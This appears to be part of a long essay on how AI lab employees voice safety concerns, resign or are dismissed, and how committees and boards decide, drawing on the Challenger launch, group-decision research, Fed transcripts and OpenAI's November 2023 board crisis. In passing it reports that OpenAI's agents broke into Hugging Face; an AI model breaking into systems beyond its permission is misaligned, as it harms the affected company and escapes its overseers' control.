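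Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $1.7 million at risk. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision and OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

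Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in June 2024. They asked labs to drop agreements that ban criticism of risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, support open criticism, and not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge when the other routes had failed, and one who judged wrongly could reveal secrets to a rival. But without it, a lab could ignore a complaint and punish the person for telling anyone else.

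### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under that much competitive pressure, but did not call it fake.

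Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He had worked there for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial stake in the industry. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared that a lab under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. Such a warning may fall outside whistleblower laws because he was not reporting a breach.

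Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

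Inside Anthropic, people seem to have been less surprised. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarised a New York Times report on an internal group chat, in which one employee said that staff had all been making the same points and the only change was that those points were now public. Another was glad that Coxon had made the discussion public. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described similar conversations at their companies, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some had urged executives to pause.

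The people in that chat already knew that colleagues shared their fears, so this doesn't look much like pluralistic ignorance, at least among them. Coxon told Time that people stayed in their jobs because they felt something close to resignation. They had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part of it safe. The obstacle for them was the belief that speaking up would change nothing, the same reason a quarter of Milliken's interviewees gave. A few messages can't show how common that belief was among thousands of staff.

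Coxon's example made it easier for others to talk, but there is less evidence that it made them leave. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before the posts to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. Benton (2026) explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had planned to write about the decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building.

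On 12 September Altman also promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. But OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI was already under pressure, so the promise can't be credited to Coxon alone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI let METR and another research group examine internal records. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. A week later the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

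Korbak was the technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him verbally, never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Internal rules for the investigation kept changing while it was under way, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that he had tried to follow the rules in force at the time.

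Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had checked in with his managers, discussed the work with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext.

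Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she said she had received for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it had not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the article had hurt their work. They had also heard a rumour about a leaked board memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

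OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and said the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

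These accounts can overlap, because a person can break a rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against a critic. OpenAI has not published the investigation, named the documents involved or said which policies each person broke. It is also unclear how much contact with METR mattered. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to that contact, but the company's remark that the problem went "beyond" that work suggests the contact may have been part of the case. METR declined to comment.

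In a similar dispute in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in February that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Counting Aschenbrenner's, there are now three cases in which OpenAI cited misconduct and the people it dismissed suspected punishment for dissent.

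The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so almost anyone the company fires from a safety team will have raised some. But people who handle secrets every day under rules that keep changing will eventually break a rule, so a company that wanted to remove a critic could usually find a violation. It would help most to know whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs.

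The effect on remaining staff depends on what they think can get them dismissed. Suppose a researcher values a frank call with an evaluator at 10 points and losing her job at minus 500. If she thinks the call carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is 5 points, less than the call is worth to her, so she makes it. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 4%, her expected loss is 20 points and she stays silent, even if OpenAI dismissed the three people for excellent reasons unrelated to calls like hers. By giving no specifics, the company may have protected their privacy or its own legal position, but it also left remaining staff to guess what the dismissals were for.

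There is little later evidence on whether the dismissals silenced anyone. The letter reported fear among the writers' former colleagues, but the writers had already left and had an interest in the answer. Forlini described continuing controversy within the company, so staff had not stopped talking altogether. OpenAI has not published counts of internal safety reports from before and after October, and a fall could mean either fear or fewer problems. Even a noisy survey of its safety staff would be better evidence than those counts.

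### Whether to leave

The three researchers urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. But on the day the letter appeared, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, wrote in Transformer that lab staff who truly put safety first should leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026).

He argued that safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved, and he asked researchers to check whether they were doing the same. He had a stake in their answer, since he was also inviting them to join efforts like his non-profit, LawZero, which had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

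Bengio accepted that there were reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. METR's investigators could examine the Hugging Face break-in partly because people like Korbak were there to help them. Benton said many safety researchers he knew had another reason, the belief that if their companies stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

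That argument depends on who the replacement would be and how often the person who stays changes a decision. If a researcher has a 2% chance each year of preventing a serious mistake, and her replacement would have a 1.5% chance, her staying adds only half a percentage point. She might do more at an evaluator or a regulator. If the lab would leave her post empty, her staying adds the full two percentage points.

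Hirschman thought that critics inside an organisation like this can feel trapped into staying, because they feel more strongly that they must prevent the worst as the organisation deteriorates. Someone who leaves a company that makes bad shoes can buy shoes elsewhere, but someone who leaves a lab still lives with whatever it builds. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War without resigning. President Johnson greeted one of them at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what that official would say, and having him there let the others feel that they had heard the other side.

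A researcher can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as the lab releasing a model after its own tests found the safeguards too weak. She should show the list to someone outside the company. Each year, she can review which decisions she has changed and whether the lab has done anything on the list.

### What departures do to the people who remain

Colleagues can learn from a resignation. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a safety problem is serious, and that a respected expert would resign over it 10% of the time if it is serious and 2% if it isn't. If she resigns over it, the chance that it is serious rises to 56%. But experts also leave because they are tired or have a better offer. If there is a further 8% chance that she leaves for such reasons, whether or not the problem is serious, and colleagues don't know why she left, her departure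 raises the chance to only 31%. Coxon gave up shares that would have vested in two months. Someone who merely wanted a new job would probably have waited, so giving up the shares made his motive easier to believe.

A resignation should hardly change the minds of colleagues who know as much as the person leaving, but they may lose an ally. If five members of a nine-person committee favour a delay and two of them resign without being replaced, release wins by four votes to three. If the lab fills both seats with people who favour release, it wins by six to three, and the resignations would have to persuade two members to switch sides to restore the old majority.

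OpenAI's safety teams have lost many people in this way. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI, and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about those risks. When Jan Leike left in May 2024, the Superalignment team he led dissolved. The Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo described as its apparent successor, disbanded in February 2026.

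The people who stay can also become more attached to the company. David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter studied fast-food restaurant workers in 1985 and found that those who had been closest to colleagues who quit became more satisfied and committed afterwards. They may have explained the departures to themselves in ways that justified staying. The result may not carry over to AI labs, where staff, unlike fast-food workers, may fear that their employer will endanger humanity. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a protest resignation will automatically make the remaining staff more critical.

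Resigning works best for someone whose information or credibility matters outside the lab, and worst for someone whose vote or technical skill is delaying a decision inside it. Before giving notice, an employee should check vesting dates, visa deadlines and health cover. She should send her safety concerns in writing to someone who is staying, so that they aren't lost when she goes. She should also have a lawyer read any exit agreement before she signs it, and keep a copy.

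## Deciding in a committee or board

An employee can take her concern to the right meeting and still lose the argument because of how the meeting works. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The company's managers reversed that advice before midnight. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

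### The Challenger launch conference

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of soot had got past them. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the sooty joints, feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching unless the seals were at 53°F or warmer.

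The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from people on the call. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, did not accept Lund's reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly for figures to back up his fear, he said he had none beyond those on the charts.

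Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, explained the problem again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody answered.

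The people above them heard almost nothing of this. The director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters testified that his staff had described the position as unanimous. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly. That night Thiokol had to prove that it was not ready, and he noticed the change only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that Boisjoly could not have proved this, because earlier joints had leaked without failing.

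Suppose everyone on the call had put the chance of disaster at 10%. They would not launch if they had to be 99% sure the shuttle was safe, but they would launch if they had to be 99% sure it would fail before stopping. Under the second rule, they would launch even at a 90% chance of disaster. Evidence about an unfamiliar danger is usually thin, so the side that has to prove its case tends to lose.

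### One evening's pressure or years of habit

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. He said the private discussion had brought out tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. A reversal based on a new reason can be a correction, but the managers had learned little that night about the danger Lund had described. The test results were old and concerned damaged rubber, while the engineers were worried that cold rubber would move too late.

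The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She argued that the mistake developed over years, through a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to the seals, explained it and fixed what they could, and the shuttle flew again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one of the fixes, a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

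The records support much of this. After finding damage to a backup seal in 1985, the booster project imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it six times in a row without the most senior managers knowing. The project also didn't classify seal erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly tracking system missed it. Thiokol had gone along with this, which weakened its case on the night. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* points out that the company argued for a delay with the same data it had used to support earlier launches.

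NASA found the engineers' advice so strange because of habit, but Thiokol dropped it within half an hour because of pressure, and the two problems need different remedies. A secret ballot of the engineers on 27 January would probably have stopped the launch. It would have done little in 1985, when even Boisjoly thought the shuttle could keep flying in normal weather. A lab can develop the same habit if it releases a model that slightly exceeds a safety limit and nothing bad happens, because the next committee will find the same excess less alarming. Preventing this takes a written limit and someone outside the project who has to approve exceptions. NASA later tried to create such a role with its independent technical authority.

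### Groupthink and its critics

Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation for Challenger was groupthink, a theory that the psychologist Irving Janis published in 1972. Janis had studied fiascos such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and he argued that members of a close-knit group can come to care more about agreeing than about judging their options realistically, especially if they are isolated, under stress and led by someone who pushes a favourite solution. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* lists overconfidence, self-censorship and stereotyping of outsiders among Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink, and reports that social scientists found strong similarities between groupthink and the launch decision.

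Anyone who starts from a disaster and looks for these symptoms will probably find some. Janis compared his fiascos with a few successes, but he chose the cases knowing how each had ended. Overconfident, self-censoring groups also make decisions that turn out well, but those decisions get less attention.

Experiments have given little support to Janis's claim that members of close-knit groups censor themselves more. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups with directive leaders considered fewer solutions, as Janis predicted, but that members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups solve a murder mystery. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but when each member had clues that the others lacked, groups containing people who knew each other did best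 because they pooled what they knew.

The Challenger launch decision does not fit groupthink well, because the people on the call worked for two organisations in three states and had argued for two hours. Janis advised leaders to keep their own preference quiet at first and to bring in outsiders. That advice has held up better than his theory that cohesion makes groups decide badly. A lab that wants better decisions has no reason to discourage friendships within its safety committee.

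### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can fail without pressure or friendship because nobody mentions the right facts. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which students met in groups of four to pick the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. B and C had four of each, and the remaining points were neutral.

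When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A, the better option. In other groups, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Different members saw different good points, so each group still had all the information between them, and the researchers had warned members that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A, and every one that did had started with at least two members who favoured it. In the version where most members began by preferring B, discussion raised support for B, the wrong answer, from 61% to 75%.

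Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know comes up unless all four leave it out:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. People also prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour, which makes the problem worse.

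Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies with 3,189 groups in 2012 and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), an experiment with three-person groups, found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision, so getting people to spend less time on familiar facts may not solve the problem. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) likewise concluded that groups mostly fail because they pool too little information overall. It also found that some groups miss the best option even when the discussion goes well, because individuals cling to their first preference.

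A release committee is exposed to all of this because labs choose its members for their different knowledge. The tester has seen the failed trials, the security engineer knows how slowly the monitoring works, and each may think what they know is too minor to raise.

### Central bankers who learned that the tape was running

Few labs let outsiders study their meetings, but the US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee. The full committee has 19 participants, 12 of whom vote. Alan Greenspan, who chaired it from 1987 to 2006, opened its policy discussions with his own proposal.

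For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings from 1989 to 1997. In corrected figures, voting members disagreed with Chairman Greenspan's proposal in 11.8% of their statements on interest rates, and non-voting members did so in 19.3% of theirs. Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents, even though those votes also covered the committee's stated leaning on future rates, where voters disagreed with him 19% of the time. Meade cites an even wider gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of published decisions.

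Some of those members may have thought the difference too small to fight over, or wanted to support a chairman who had to defend the decision in Congress. A near-unanimous vote is therefore a poor measure of how much a committee's members agree, though it doesn't show that they were bullied. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) also attributes the members' public unity to the chair's unusual power over the outcome.

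In October 1993, most members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings. They had thought the tapes were erased. The Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Because the committee had not planned this change, researchers could compare how members talked before and after it. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman.

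In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyse the same eight years. In the policy discussion, members made about 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke at greater length and used 45% more numbers. Newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, changed most. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, they cut back further on questions and spoke more like people who agreed with Greenspan.

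But in the earlier part of the meeting, when members describe the economy, the newcomers brought more data and covered a wider range of topics, and colleagues became more likely to take up the subjects the newcomers raised. Hansen and colleagues think the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They studied only what members said, so they can't tell whether interest rate decisions improved. The Fed also began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may explain some of the missing short remarks but doesn't easily explain the difference between new and old members.

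A lab can try to keep the benefit without the harm by requiring each member to prepare written evidence under their own name and keeping the discussion off the record. However, members who fear the formal record may settle the matter privately before the meeting.

### Directors who think they are alone

Company directors oppose management even less often than central bankers oppose their chairman. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013) studied the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Management presented a single option on 99% of the issues, and the boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%. The boards did ask for more information on 8% of issues and take some initiative on another 8.1%. A chief executive may also drop a plan after hearing that directors dislike it, and the minutes would not show that. But a board that is given only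 one option has to come up with an alternative itself before it can vote for one. OpenAI's board made a rare exception to this deference when it dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023.

Directors may also misjudge what their colleagues think. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors, who are not company managers, at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. Directors at struggling companies tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about the strategy. Those who did were less likely to speak up, and their companies were more likely to keep the failing strategy. This is pluralistic ignorance among experienced people whose job is to object. It was weaker on boards whose members were friends, which is further evidence against the theory of groupthink.

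Chief executives can end up misinformed too. *Set up for a Fall* used surveys of American executives and directors from 2001 to 2007 and found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were slower to change strategy when their companies did badly. That may eventually have made them more likely to lose their jobs. The surveys can't rule out that stubborn leaders attract flatterers. Even so, a chief executive who wants to keep the job has a selfish reason to find out who disagrees.

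### A procedure for the meeting

No experiment has tested the following six steps together on a safety committee. The evidence for each step comes from other settings, and some of it is weak.

The committee should begin by writing down the burden of proof, before anyone sees the test results. For example, it might release a model only if members judge the chance of a serious incident to be below 2%. The main evidence for this step is Challenger, which is only one case, but the arithmetic behind it is hard to dispute. A strict standard will block some safe models. The committee should decide deliberately how much of that to accept, which it can't do if the standard changes during the discussion, as it did on the call before the Challenger launch.

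Each member should then write down, alone, their evidence and their estimate of the risk. In the earlier example of nine reviewers, this cut the error rate from about 25% to 10%. In a 1955 variation on Asch's experiment, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people conformed far less if they had first written down their own answer. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people mention more of the facts only they know if they try to recall them before the meeting.

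Writing down a verdict can also make people defend it against good arguments. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the evidence. So someone outside the committee should collect the papers and circulate the facts, but hold back the estimates until members have read the facts. This takes each member a few hours.

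In the discussion, junior members should speak before senior ones, and the chair should speak last. Cascade theory supports this order because people defer to the best-informed speaker, and Leana's experiment shows the harm a directive leader can do. But Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2001 that when experts care about looking competent, starting with the least able can sometimes produce less information. Speaking first also puts pressure on the most vulnerable members, who may simply guess what the boss wants. They are safer if they start with facts from the circulated papers and leave their verdict for the ballot.

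The first vote should be sealed. The chair announces the split without names, and the members then discuss it before a final, open vote. The gap between what central bankers said and how they voted suggests that an open vote alone hides disagreement, but the experiments on anonymity that Bond and Smith reviewed were inconclusive. In a committee of five, members can often guess who voted which way even when the vote is sealed. The final vote should be open because a sealed vote lets members avoid defending bad reasons.

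Anyone who still disagrees should write a short dissent, which the committee should send with its recommendation to whoever can overrule it. If Thiokol had been required to attach a dissent, NASA's senior officials would have read Boisjoly's argument alongside the managers' recommendation. Since newer Fed members became more cautious when they knew that the public would read their words, the lab should keep dissents confidential for a fixed period. Even so, some people will stay quiet to avoid leaving a written record, and the dissents that others write may be disclosed in a lawsuit.

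The last step, for close or consequential decisions, is a second meeting at least a day later. Janis recommended one based mostly on his case studies, and there is little direct evidence that it works. It is most useful when it gives someone time to run a missing test. Managers can also use the delay to wear down dissenters, so anyone who changes their vote should write down what they have learned since the first meeting. The committee should set the date in advance, because otherwise it can end up delaying a model indefinitely without deciding to.

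### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Many organisations prefer the simpler remedy of appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. The role is easy to arrange, and it takes no courage because everyone knows the chair assigned it. Groups with a devil's advocate have solved hidden profiles better than groups in free discussion, but with more ill feeling.

Groups respond better to sincere dissent than to an assigned devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a person was assigned to argue the same view. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more solutions, and more original ones. The devil's advocate sometimes led them to think up new arguments for what they already believed. In a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups of employees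 and managers chose what further information to read. Groups that agreed from the start mostly chose articles that supported their view. Real disagreement corrected this bias better than a devil's advocate did.

Dissent can help a group decide well even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 135 three-person groups tried to solve a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool their information to find the best answer. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never succeeded. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when none had started with the right answer, because they discussed the evidence more thoroughly.

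A chair can use sealed written estimates to find out whether anyone already has a sincere doubt, since nobody can be ordered to have one. The chair can then ask for the case behind the highest and lowest estimates without asking whose they are. If everyone agrees, a devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback, though an outside evaluator with no stake in the release is probably better. The chair should be wary of making the same person devil's advocate every time, because colleagues soon come to treat the objection as a ritual.

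### Five people and one release

Suppose a lab's release committee has five members and is deciding on a model that manages hospital computer systems. A serious incident would cost $500 million, counting harm to people outside the company. A month's delay to add safeguards would cost $10 million. Even a delay that removed all the risk would be worth it only if the risk were above

$10 million ÷ $500 million = 2%

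The committee therefore agrees to release the model only if its members judge the risk to be below 2%. All five have read in a summary that the model refused 98% of harmful requests in English. Four of them each also know something that no other member knows.

| Member | What only this member knows | Risk estimate, alone | Risk estimate, after reading everyone's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tester | In a quick trial in Portuguese, the model complied with 9 of 30 harmful requests | 1.5% | 6% |
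| Security engineer | Monitoring takes six hours to flag misuse | 1% | 5% |
| Policy adviser | The first big customer runs hospitals in Brazil | 1% | 4% |
| Head of product | The customer would accept a two-week delay | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chair | Nothing beyond the summary | 1% | 4% |

In an ordinary meeting, the chair says the model looks ready, the head of product agrees, and the tester decides that 30 trials in a language nobody has mentioned aren't worth raising. The members vote five to none for release. Each of them privately puts the risk below 2%, so a secret ballot would have given the same result.

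Under the procedure, the members hand in their papers on Monday and read one another's facts on Tuesday. On Wednesday the tester speaks first and describes the Portuguese trial. The security engineer then explains that nobody would notice such misuse for six hours. The sealed vote is four to one for delay. The head of product writes a dissent arguing, fairly, that 30 trials are too few to justify making a customer wait, and the committee orders 300 more.

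Six days later, engineers have retrained the model to refuse harmful requests and cut the monitoring delay to ten minutes. The model now complies with 3 of 300 harmful requests in Portuguese. Four members put the risk at about 1% and vote to release. The security engineer puts it at 3% because the new monitoring has run for only two days, and her dissent goes to the chief executive with the recommendation. The committee is right to reverse its earlier decision because the danger has changed.

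The first meeting added two days and cost the lab about $0.7 million. The second added six days and cost $2 million. If the middle estimate of 4% was right and the fixes cut the risk to 1%, they saved an expected $15 million. But most releases won't have a hidden problem. If one in ten does, the expected saving is $1.5 million per release, which is less than the $2.7 million cost of holding both meetings every time. On these figures, the lab should hold the second meeting only when the first finds a problem, which would cost about $0.9 million per release on average.

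## Holding a decision against a staff revolt: OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than nine in ten employees then threatened to leave, and late the following Tuesday the board agreed to take him back. The evidence about this reversal is unusually detailed because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, and lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath.

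The witnesses were describing events more than 18 months old, and some still owned shares worth billions of dollars. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right about Altman.

### How four directors came to agree

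Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outside directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most board members were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened when several directors left in quick succession.

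The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would find a way to end them.

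In testimony quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to the decision to remove Altman. Altman had said that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one (*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*). Altman had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that took place without the safety board's review, or told directors about ChatGPT before the company released it. He had said that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and that McCauley wanted Toner off the board of directors. The sixth incident was his slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board of directors.

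Murati testified that she did not believe Altman had told her the truth about the legal department (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 Bay Area, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The directors had not tested their evidence. Sutskever testified in a deposition that he never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute, what Kwon had told Altman. He also had not spoken to others the memo named as witnesses, and he knew of no director who had. When asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him, that he had fully believed what Murati told him, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

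### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman. It also named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

On Friday, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and published its decision minutes later. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned that evening. Three senior researchers then resigned too.

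On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A director of a nonprofit with OpenAI's charter could defend that in principle, but the executives' immediate concern was whether the company would survive the week.

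That weekend the board also discussed a proposal for the rival lab Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday, Altman returned to the office to negotiate. By then Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was trying to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours. When he asked how things were going with the board, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors issued a statement standing by their decision, again without examples, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over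 any specific disagreement about safety.

Overnight into Monday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. That day, employees published a letter telling the board to reinstate both men and resign. The signers said they might otherwise leave for the new group, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati's name was first on the list. Sutskever also signed, and apologised publicly.

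Late on Tuesday evening, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

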